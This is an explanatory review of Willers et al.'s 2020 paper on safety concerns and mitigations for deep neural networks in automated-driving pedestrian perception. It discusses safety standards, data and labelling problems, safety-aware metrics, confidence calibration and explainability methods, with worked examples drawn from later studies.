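# Willers et al. (2020) on the Safety Concerns of Deep Learning in Driving Perception

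## Why the paper was written: car safety standards and learned perception before 2020

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) is a workshop paper by Oliver Willers, Sebastian Sudholt, Shervin Raafatnia and Stephanie Abrecht, who all worked on automated driving at the German car-parts supplier Robert Bosch GmbH. It examines the use of deep neural networks (DNNs) in perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A DNN is a layered model whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. The paper lists nine reasons why a perception DNN may be unsafe, or hard to show safe, and ten ways to reduce these problems.

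The preprint is dated 23 January 2020. Springer published the paper that August on pages 336 to 350 of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2020 Workshops* (2020), edited by António Casimiro, Frank Ortmeier and colleagues. SAFECOMP is a long-running conference on the safety of computer systems, and it had four workshops that year. The paper was part of WAISE 2020, the Third International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, according to *39th SAFECOMP Workshops 2020* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. The workshops took place online in September because of the pandemic. KI Absicherung, a German research project on safe AI for automated driving, partly funded the paper.

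In the abstract, Willers and colleagues call safety concerns the main reason why robots, drones and automated vehicles did not yet use deep learning at large scale. They offer no evidence for ranking safety above other obstacles such as cost or law. Their claim also describes January 2020, and driverless taxi services have since opened to the public in several American and Chinese cities. The underlying difficulty remains, and it starts with how a perception network is created.

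### How a network learns to find pedestrians

Willers and colleagues think driving needs deep learning because the road is an "open context", which nobody can specify in every detail. For example, no programmer can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, because people crouch, push prams and wear ponchos, and every variation changes thousands of pixel values.

To build a dataset, developers record camera images, and annotators draw a box around each person. The dataset consists of many pairs, each containing an image xᵢ and its label yᵢ. The network passes an image's pixel values through its layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to do a calculation on the numbers it receives, then passes the result on. The last layer outputs probabilities. In a classification task, a function called softmax converts the raw scores into class probabilities that add up to one, so the network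 might classify a patch of the image as "pedestrian" with probability 0.9.

At the start the weights are arbitrary, and so are the probabilities. Developers measure the error with a loss function, typically the negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights. A patch that shows a pedestrian adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives only 0.1. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, developers repeat this over many small random batches of images until the loss stops falling.

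The aim is to learn the true joint distribution p(X, Y) of images and labels. That distribution is unknown, so the dataset has to represent it, and the network makes errors wherever its approximation is poor. Suppose that most of the recordings come from dry days, and only a handful show a person under a large umbrella, with head and shoulders hidden. These images contribute almost nothing to the sum above, so training can reach a very low loss even if the network detects people under umbrellas poorly.

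### Faults, insufficiencies and two standards

The car industry already had a safety standard for electronics when deep learning arrived. ISO 26262, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by what ISO calls "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems. When a cable breaks, a memory cell flips or a programmer confuses metres with feet, the system departs from its design, and engineers have established methods to prevent or catch such faults. Both editions explicitly exclude nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

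A network that misses a person under an umbrella has no fault in the sense used by ISO 26262. The camera works, the chip multiplies correctly, and the weights are the ones training produced. A second car running the same software on the same image would miss the same person. A developer could therefore follow ISO 26262 fully and still release this detector.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 21448, covers such cases. ISO published it in January 2019 as a "publicly available specification", not yet a full standard (ISO, 2019). It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or reasonably foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a function that works as built but can still lead to a hazard. The specification excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, so a manufacturer needs both documents.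 The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022, and its definition of insufficiencies also includes gaps in a function's specification (ISO, 2022). This fits learned perception well, because a pedestrian detector never had a complete specification.

In 2019, though, SOTIF was not well suited to self-driving cars. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) noted that ISO/PAS 21448 concentrated on driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human remains in charge. Machine learning matters most at levels 3 to 5, where the system takes over the driving.

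Willers et al. raise a deeper difficulty with achieving SOTIF, which requires engineers to understand the limits of their system and the conditions that expose them. People describe these conditions in terms of meaning, such as rain, dusk, or a person half hidden by a parked van. But a DNN operates on pixel values, and the pattern that causes it to fail may not correspond to anything a person would think to name. Willers et al. therefore conclude that learned components need their own safety analysis.

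### The project behind the paper

KI Absicherung (roughly, "AI assurance") aimed to supply such an analysis for the German car industry. The project ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* gives the total budget as €41 million, of which the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs paid €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, was deputy leader and scientific coordinator. Bosch, BMW, Audi, Opel, Continental, ZF, Intel, several universities and Fraunhofer IKS, an institute for safe software systems, also took part. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* gives the number of partners as 28, probably because it includes the three external technology firms and the company that managed the project.

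The partners wanted to make a case that an AI function was safe, one that an outsider could check, and they chose pedestrian detection as the test case. *KI Absicherung*, from fortiss, a Munich research institute that contributed to the work, explains that such a case is needed because a highly automated car has no driver to take over in an emergency and the established safety processes do not transfer easily to machine learning. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving* (Hüger, 2021), a talk from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, adds that test driving alone cannot show that a car is plausibly safe, especially when software updates keep changing it. According to the same talk, the partners built five versions of their pedestrian detector, with outputs ranging from flat boxes in the image to the three-dimensional pose of the body.

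The Bosch preprint came out less than seven months after the project began and was written before the consortium had results to report. It is an early attempt to identify what the argument would have to address.

### What earlier authors had left abstract

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The idea of writing one for a neural network was almost two decades old by 2020. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), the York computer scientists Kurd and Kelly observed that safety-critical industries used neural networks only in advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for giving them more responsibility. Under the four criteria they proposed, a network must map inputs to outputs as intended, behave predictably and repeatably, tolerate faulty inputs, and not produce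 hazardous outputs. They set out these criteria in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims until each one can be supported by evidence.

Kurd and Kelly's criteria are reasonable goals, but they give engineers little practical guidance. An engineer would struggle to show that a pedestrian detector maps its inputs correctly when no complete list of correct mappings exists. Kurd and Kelly left the detailed supporting arguments for later work, and Willers and colleagues describe the criteria as purely functional.

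A group around Simon Burton, also of Bosch, brought the method to automated driving. In their 2017 safety case for a camera-based object detector, they claimed that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies is acceptable and supported the claim with arguments about the causes of those insufficiencies, such as training data that do not reflect the environment. In 2019 Burton and colleagues examined how much a test result adds to such a case. They wrote the requirement on the network as a contract under which, for any input that meets stated assumptions, the output must satisfy stated guarantees with at least a set probability. A test score supports the contract only if passing the test implies that this probability holds on the road. The test images must therefore be representative and able to expose the network's weaknesses, and the score must track actual performance.

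They tested this on partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a small network on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs, and covered the lower half of each pedestrian it detected in 383 test images from Munich. They then compared the network's internal activations with and without the cover. One channel responded to the lower body in about 85% of cases when the legs were visible and in 5% when they were not. They had chosen channels that respond to legs, and they measured activations rather than missed pedestrians, so the result does not show how often hiding the legs causes a missed detection. It does show a dependence on visible legs that counting hits and misses would not have revealed.

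Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), working mainly at Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute, surveyed the literature broadly in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*. They searched the Scopus database in September 2018 and narrowed the 885 documents they found to 43. They kept only work in which an error by the network could itself lead to harm, and excluded systems with an independent safety channel. From the 43 papers they extracted ten challenges and 54 methods. For example, they list simulation and data augmentation (making altered copies of existing images) as methods for dealing with training data that do not match the place of use.

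The catalogue's compilers acknowledge that they could not obtain the full text of 28 candidate papers, that nobody double-checked what each reader extracted, and that some links between methods and challenges rest on the team's own judgement. Willers and colleagues object that nobody had yet shown the list to be valid or the methods to be effective. That is fair, although their own list has no systematic search behind it and rests on their expertise and the works they cite. They wanted to add depth by explaining the technical root of each problem and what each remedy can and cannot do.

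### From safety concern to hazard

The central term of the paper is the safety concern, an underlying issue that "may negatively affect the safety of a system". Willers and colleagues connect it to the vocabulary of SOTIF in a short causal chain. Applied to an emergency brake that relies on the detector with too few umbrellas in its training data, the chain runs as follows:

1. The safety concern is that the training data are a poor match for the real world. It belongs to the way developers made the network, and exists before any car leaves the factory.
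2. The concern leads to a functional insufficiency. The finished network is weak at recognising people whose head and shoulders are out of sight. On most days nobody notices.
3. A triggering condition exposes the weakness (the paper's own term is "triggering event"). On a wet evening a woman with a large umbrella steps off the kerb.
4. The insufficiency and the triggering condition together produce an erroneous output: the network reports an empty road.
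5. A hazard may follow, if the brake stays off while the car drives towards her.

The last step may not happen, because the DNN is one component among several. A radar may report an obstacle on a parallel path, or later processing may reject the network's answer as implausible. The chain also explains why a long record of trouble-free driving is weak evidence of safety. The insufficiency has been in the car from the start, and it may have caused no trouble only because no one with an umbrella has crossed at the wrong moment.

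Some concerns cause failures in this way, by directly producing an insufficiency, while others hide failures by making the network hard to assess. A DNN turns an image into points in a space with very many dimensions, and people can attach almost no meaning to the regions of that space. An engineer who inspects the weights of the faulty detector will not find one that stands for umbrellas. This makes it hard to apply fault tree analysis, a standard method that traces a failure back through its possible causes.

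The paper does not separate its nine concerns into those that weaken a network and those that hide its weaknesses, and some would belong in both groups. For example, training a network on recordings from dry days weakens it, but if developers draw their test images from the same days, the network will pass despite that weakness.

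## The 2020 list: six concerns about data and testing, with their remedies

Willers and colleagues number their concerns SC-1 to SC-9 and their mitigation approaches MA-1 to MA-10, but don't group either list. The KI Absicherung partners later sorted the concerns into three groups, which Hüger presented in 2021: data, characteristics of the network, and metrics. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, placed five of the nine under data: unrepresentative data, change over time, rare situations, poor separation of training and test data, and faulty labels. These five and the concern about metrics determine whether developers can trust a good test result.

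### Data that do not match the road (SC-1)

Developers need recordings that resemble the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving system should work, such as road types, weather and time of day. They can only describe that domain by listing things they can name, such as rain or children on the pavement, and the list may leave out something that changes the image, such as camera position. If the camera is mounted at one height in the test fleet, but sits lower in a production model or is tilted by a degree because of factory tolerances, every pedestrian appears from an angle that the training data lack.

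The proposed remedy is a well-justified data acquisition strategy (MA-1). Developers first list the factors that matter in the ODD, including mounting tolerances and predictable changes such as sensor ageing. They then check that the recordings contain these variations at the intended frequencies.

The second step looks for gaps in the raw data, for example with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses each image x into a short code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training minimises

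−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second measures how far the encoder's codes deviate from a standard normal distribution and keeps them close together, so neighbouring codes tend to represent similar images. Developers can then find sparse regions of this space and select recordings from them, including ones they would not have thought to request.

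Willers and colleagues do not test the idea on driving data. The autoencoder learns from the same recordings, so it cannot reveal a situation that nobody filmed. It may also discard small details, because a distant pedestrian of a few dozen pixels hardly affects the reconstruction error. A Bosch team that included two of the original authors later revised the list in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). They note that the written specification is limited too, because the combinations become practically infinite at the level of pixels. Developers have to record under varied real conditions and hope to capture the unspecified details by chance.

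### A world that changes after training (SC-2)

Even a perfect dataset goes out of date. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets. A detector trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. That is better than missing the rider entirely, but a system that predicts movement at walking pace could miscalculate when the rider will reach the crossing.

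The remedy is continuous learning and updating (MA-10). The car recognises new and useful data, using its network or some other mechanism, and sends them to a data centre. Developers train a new version of the network there and validate it, and the car receives the update over the air or in a workshop.

Willers and colleagues are wary of letting the network learn inside the car. Each adjustment of the weights produces a new model, and someone has to show that it is safe. The car has little computing power for that task and few or no reliable labels to check the new model against. A data centre has the computing power and the labels, but offline updating still depends on recognising new data. If a network confidently labels scooter riders as pedestrians, its output gives no sign that their images should be sent back for training. Reliable confidence estimates would help here, as they would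 with unrepresentative data and rare situations.

### Rare critical situations (SC-4)

Traffic has a "long tail" of situations that are each very unlikely but may be dangerous, such as a person lying in the road at night. Willers and colleagues divide testing (MA-5) by whether anyone can foresee the problem.

Willers et al. recommend targeted tests for foreseeable problems. One source of test cases is HAZOP (hazard and operability), in which engineers examine a system part by part and ask how each part could deviate from its intended behaviour. CV-HAZOP applies this procedure to computer vision and provides a large catalogue of situations known to be critical, which developers can compare with their test data. Another method is search-based testing, in which an algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next inputs to test. In a simulator, it might lower the sun step by step, find where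 the detector's confidence drops, and concentrate further tests there.

Many such tests need artificial images, and an image that looks realistic to a person may still differ from camera data at the pixel level. Developers therefore have to show that simulator results also hold on the road, which Willers and colleagues call highly non-trivial. Targeted tests also cover only the conditions someone chose to vary.

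Unforeseen problems turn up only by chance, in field data that developers collect at random. A short calculation shows how slow this is. If a situation occurs independently at an average rate of once per million kilometres, the probability of meeting it at least once in d kilometres is

P = 1 − e^(−d / 1,000,000)

Setting P to 0.95 gives d = 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about three million kilometres. A hundred test cars would each have to drive 30,000 km. They would then be likely to encounter the situation at least once, but one encounter gives little information about how often the detector fails. The detector would have to pass 29 encounters in a row to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than one in ten (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Meeting the situation 29 times takes about 29 million kilometres on average. If the tail contained a thousand different situations of this rarity,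 a three-million-kilometre test would still miss about 50 of them. Willers and colleagues therefore consider brute-force coverage infeasible and want field tests combined with the other methods.

Adding staged rare scenes to the main test set makes it unsuitable for estimating average performance. The estimate is valid only if training, test and road data are independent samples from the same distribution. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is lying down, and a detector misses half of these people and 1% of everyone else. Its miss rate on the road is about 1%, but in a test set where one pedestrian in ten is lying down, the measured rate is 5.9%.

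A separate set of difficult scenes avoids the distortion, but someone still has to choose them, and the scenes that look difficult to a person may not be the ones the network handles badly. Abrecht and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, where many easy images produce a good average that hides poor results in the tail. Developers need both kinds of test set and should report the results separately.

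In deep analysis of test results during development (MA-6), developers tag images with details such as weather, distance and occlusion, then look for conditions under which errors cluster. Willers and colleagues would also examine correct answers that came with high uncertainty. If a detector reports every object with a confidence score above 0.5 and gives a person 0.51, it has found that person almost by luck. Developers then add suitable data, retrain and test again. However, each round teaches them something about the test images, which creates another problem.

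### Test data that are too familiar (SC-7)

A camera produces many nearly identical images per second. If developers split the frames at random between the training and test sets, the same pedestrian may appear in both, in frames taken a fraction of a second apart. The network can then pass the test by recognising a scene almost identical to one in its training data. Repeated drives through the same streets have a similar effect.

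Reusing a test set can inflate results even when its images are kept separate from the training data. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all miss 10% of pedestrians on the road, with independent errors. On a test set of 1,000 pedestrians, each measured miss rate will vary by about one percentage point by chance, and the lowest of the 20 will typically be near 8%. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score overstates its performance, even without cheating.

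Data partitioning guidelines (MA-7) address the first problem. Developers keep consecutive frames in the same part of the data, ideally record test data on different days and in different places from the rest, and have someone review the split. Abrecht and colleagues point out that in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images, each city appears in only one part of the data.

Guidelines on splitting data do little to prevent the reuse of test sets, so Willers and colleagues require that the final evaluation set stay unseen until the final test. Abrecht and colleagues suggest withholding such a set from developers altogether, but observe that information about it still leaks if developers can submit one model after another. Labelled data are expensive, so developers are always under pressure to reuse a test set. Regular updates to cars on the road add to that pressure, since every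 new version needs a credible test.

### Faulty labels (SC-8)

Labels are used both to train a network and to test it. Errors in them can make a detector look worse or better than it is. If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian and the network detects her, the evaluation counts a false alarm. The evaluation doesn't count a dangerous miss when the network and the annotator both overlooked her.

Willers and colleagues propose strict labelling guidelines for each task, with checks that annotators follow them (MA-8). Annotators should also record details such as the weather, so that developers can count how often each condition occurs. This also supports the data strategy against SC-1.

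Even well-known datasets have missing labels. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every visible object again and asked at least eleven people to classify each one. They found 60% more objects than were originally labelled in KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012, and 5.1% more in Cityscapes. Much of the KITTI gap comes from small objects and from regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". When they counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class annotators largely agreed on, the missing boxes amounted to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. These smaller figures are probably more relevant to safety, and they are still not negligible.

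The new labels greatly changed the detectors' average precision, a common score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises. On KITTI, the detector RT-DETR fell from 78.5 under the old labels to 27.3 under the new ones, while Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of models as largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO went from fourth of six to first. They suspect that the detectors fine-tuned on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. If so, those detectors had learned to ignore what the annotators chose to ignore.

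Checking that annotators followed the guidelines does not help if the mistake is in the guidelines. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found such a case in data from lidar, a laser scanner. A typical rotating lidar takes 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, and in that time a car at 30 metres per second travels three metres. The datasets they studied assign one time to all boxes in a sweep, but annotators appear to have fitted the boxes to laser points captured before or after that time. In sequences from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a company dataset, boxes were off by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel, and the error tended to grow with speed.

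The team examined only ten sequences per dataset and chose the fastest ones for Argoverse 2, so the average error across the full datasets may be smaller. To gauge the effect of such errors, it added random errors of the measured size to Argoverse 2's validation labels. One leading detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its 2.3-point lead over an earlier leading method.

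Software can help find suspicious labels, but not reliably enough to replace people. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) tested such methods on KITTI's pedestrian labels, and even the best missed up to 66% of the errors.

### Metrics that ignore danger (SC-9)

Even with perfect labels, standard metrics don't account for how dangerous a missed detection is. Willers and colleagues describe a car that travels at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would take a minute to reach the pedestrian, so it has plenty of time to detect them, but standard metrics count this miss the same as one directly in front of the bumper.

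At 30 km/h a car covers 8.3 metres per second. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes hard, at 6 m/s², it stops within about 8 metres. Now take two detectors and a test with 100 pedestrians, of whom 20 stand within that distance and the rest are 500 metres away:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed, of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Recall (share of pedestrians found) | 90% | 90% |
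| Missed within stopping distance, of 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Recall within stopping distance | 100% | 50% |

Willers and colleagues conclude that common metrics will "inevitably" make a network look less safe than it is. That is true of detector A, but detector B looks safer than it is, because it scores 90% while missing half the people in immediate danger. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* has a real example from KITTI.

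The scene in that 2025 paper contains nine objects. The detector finds five of them with no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. But the proposed safety score is zero, because one of the missed objects is a cyclist and a collision with the cyclist would probably be fatal.

Evaluating performance with respect to safety (MA-9) means checking whether the detector finds every object that matters to the driving function, or at least reports low confidence when it may be wrong. It also means looking at errors over time. Tracking software can fill in a single missed frame, because a pedestrian moves very little in a tenth of a second. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car travels 1.4 metres during one missed frame and 14 metres during ten in a row. A detector that misses 10% of frames would almost never miss ten in a row if misses were independent, but consecutive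 frames look alike, so whatever hides a person in one frame is likely to hide her in the next. The average miss rate does not show whether misses come in long runs.

Willers and colleagues left the design of such metrics open, and researchers have since proposed many. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake for an object it missed. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with reaction time t needs a deceleration of

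a = v² / (2(R − vt))

With the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues assume, the pedestrian 500 metres away requires braking at 0.07 m/s², which no passenger would feel. A pedestrian seven metres away requires 7.7 m/s², an emergency stop. On the driving dataset nuScenes, 70% to 84% of missed objects, each tracked over time, stayed in the "safe" range below 2 m/s². For phantom objects, Kaul and colleagues add up the unnecessary braking over time, so a long-lasting phantom that causes moderate braking can score worse than a brief one that causes hard braking.

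Some evidence also suggests that safety-aware scores track accidents better. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that rewards a detector for covering the whole object as seen from the car and for not placing it too far away. In their earlier simulations, the magnitude of this score's correlation with the collision rate was 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision. They also trained a driving model with more emphasis on the near side of objects. Its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while its standard detection score dropped by about one point. The same team designed and tested the score, and neither result comes from cars on real roads.

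Deciding which objects matter remains difficult. In Kaul and colleagues' results, roughly 90% of the missed cars with critical braking scores were not in the vehicle's path; they got those scores because the collision check ignored lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their metrics to find failures worth a closer look, but advise against using them for safety certification. *EPSM* (2025), which presents a joint safety score for object and lane detection, also cautions that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

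## The 2020 list: three concerns about the network itself, with their remedies

Better data, labels and metrics would ease the remaining three concerns but not remove them. People cannot follow how a DNN arrives at its output (SC-3), its confidence scores can be misleading (SC-5), and small changes to an image can alter the DNN's output (SC-6).

### Incomprehensible behaviour (SC-3)

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as "the emergency brake does not fire", and breaks it down into possible causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. The engineer continues until each branch ends in a basic event with a known failure rate, such as a broken cable. If two parts each fail independently with a probability of one in a million per hour, an OR gate gives about two in a million, and an AND gate gives one in a trillion.

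In a fault tree for a perception DNN, one branch ends at "the network misses the pedestrian". The engineer can't break that event down any further, because every output depends on a huge number of weights, and the same weights detect other pedestrians correctly. Common cause analysis, which checks whether supposedly independent parts could fail for the same reason, runs into the same problem. A camera network and a lidar network might both be poor at detecting people under umbrellas, and nobody can rule that out by reading the weights. If they do share that weakness, the failure probability calculated at the AND gate is too low, because it assumes the two networks fail independently.

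Willers and colleagues see this as a consequence of letting a network learn its own features. They don't expect anyone to turn the black box into a white box in the foreseeable future, and they propose "gray-box" methods (MA-3) that give partial insight.

One of their examples is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which produces a heat map of the image regions that contributed to a result. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids Aᵏ, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score y for "pedestrian" would change with each value in a grid, averages these gradients into a weight αₖ, and adds up the weighted grids:

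heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ), with αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ over all positions i, j

If the map for a detected pedestrian is brightest over the zebra crossing, developers know to test the network on people who cross elsewhere. Another gray-box method makes the network output attributes of an object as well as its class. A detector might report a head and two legs along with "pedestrian", and engineers can check those attributes.

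Willers and colleagues think such methods can make test results more informative and help estimate uncertainty, for example when the decisive parts of an image are unusual for the class. But they concede that gray-box methods cannot support an analytical safety evaluation, and that someone has to show that the methods are trustworthy.

Some heat maps fail simple checks. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), on driving images, describes two of these checks. Researchers either replace the trained weights with random ones or train the network on shuffled labels, then see whether the maps change. Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, another popular method, failed because its maps stayed the same when the weights in the higher layers changed.

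Passing these checks does not prove that a map shows what the detector relied on. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, examined this with 300 detected pedestrians from each of two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. The maps came from D-RISE, which hides random parts of an image 2,000 times and records how the detection changes. Florez-Zela then deleted each map's highest-ranked pixels step by step and measured the area under the curve of remaining detection strength. A small area should mean that the detection depended on those pixels.

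However, a detection with low initial confidence has a small area almost regardless of the map. Initial confidence and area had a correlation of 0.70 on PIE and 0.82 on JAAD, so the least confident detections misleadingly appeared to have the best explanations. Among detections of similar, medium confidence, the maps were still less faithful on PIE than on JAAD, so a developer can't assume that a heat map method validated on one dataset works equally well on another. D-RISE also can't explain a pedestrian the detector missed, so the study had to leave out the cases a safety engineer most needs to understand.

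*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a monitor that relates the reliability of perception to operating conditions, in terms people can read, without interpreting the network's weights. In tests on driving data, the monitor improved safety more than other leading monitors while keeping the system available. Its explanations may be more useful for SOTIF than a heat map, because engineers describe triggering conditions in the same terms. However, the monitor still depends on someone having thought of the relevant conditions.

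### Unreliable confidence (SC-5)

Every detector will receive images it cannot interpret, because they differ from its training data or because of problems such as motion blur. If its confidence drops in these cases, the car can give more weight to other sensors, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to the driver. Willers and colleagues therefore consider reliable confidence vital to a safety case, although it may not make the detector better at finding people.

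It is tempting to use the highest softmax probability as the confidence. For raw scores zₖ, the softmax formula is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities can be far from accurate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy.

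Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all training images correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts an image's loss from 0.105 to 0.010. On new images, the extra confidence is often unjustified. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

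Far from the training data, the problem can become extreme. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose units output max(0, t), known as rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. If someone multiplies an input x by an ever larger number α, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the score for class k is

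fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. The gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Under a mild condition, confidence approaches 1 for almost every starting point x.

Willers and colleagues cite this theorem without mentioning that it does not directly apply to images, an important limitation that Hein and colleagues themselves state. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale an image indefinitely. The evidence that image classifiers can be very confident about meaningless inputs comes from experiments.

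The proposed remedy is to enable the output of reliable confidence information (MA-2), and the paper describes three ways to do this:

- **Recalibration** corrects the scores after training. In temperature scaling, developers divide all raw scores by one number T, which they choose on held-out data. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.
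- **Monte Carlo dropout** runs the same image through the network several times and switches off a random selection of units each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. Hüger presented it as KI Absicherung's example of a method for this concern.
- **Bayesian weights** replace each fixed weight with a normal distribution. The network draws new weights for each pass, and developers again look at the average and the spread.

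To check whether any of this works, Willers and colleagues point to the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, then compare the accuracy in each bin Bₘ with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A related measure, the maximum calibration error, takes the largest gap instead of the average. Both depend heavily on the number of bins. Suppose a network makes 500 predictions with confidence 0.9 and 500 with confidence 0.7, and 80% of each group are correct. With a separate bin for each group, both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. If all 1,000 predictions share one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is 0 and the same network appears perfectly calibrated. Willers and colleagues leave open how to decide whether a confidence measure is reliable enough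 for driving.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the object detection version of ECE replaces accuracy with precision, the share of detections that correspond to a real object. A pedestrian for whom the detector outputs no box therefore does not affect the score, so a detector could be perfectly calibrated and still miss many people.

Recent results favour recalibration over dropout. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested several methods on a camera detector and a lidar detector with data from nuScenes. They also applied ten kinds of disturbance to the camera and lidar data, at three levels of severity. The table gives the detection version of ECE in percent, where lower is better:

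| Method | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | Lidar, normal | Lidar, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.5 | – | 16.5 | – |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Isotonic regression recalibrates a detector by fitting a step-shaped curve from raw confidence to the observed share of correct detections. Monte Carlo dropout did slightly worse than no calibration and also reduced detection accuracy. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this partly to combining boxes from several passes, which tends to merge neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. Dropout may therefore do better in simpler tasks, but a pedestrian detector needs it to work on crowded streets.

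Recalibration greatly reduced the error, but the remaining error was more than twice as high on disturbed data. The correction is based on held-out data that resemble the training data, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in new environments, finds that calibration often fails when conditions change. The last method in the table adjusts the correction for each object by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of correctly detected training objects. This reduced the error on disturbed data only slightly further.

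Even successful calibration doesn't recover the objects a detector misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved calibration, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear weather. Better-calibrated confidence helps only if another part of the car can respond to it.

### Brittleness (SC-6)

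A DNN is brittle if its output changes a lot when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Noise, rain or a slight rotation can be enough. Abrecht and colleagues mention a network that classified a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar onto the image. They also count flickering as brittleness, as when a detector finds a pedestrian in one video frame, misses her in the next and then finds her again.

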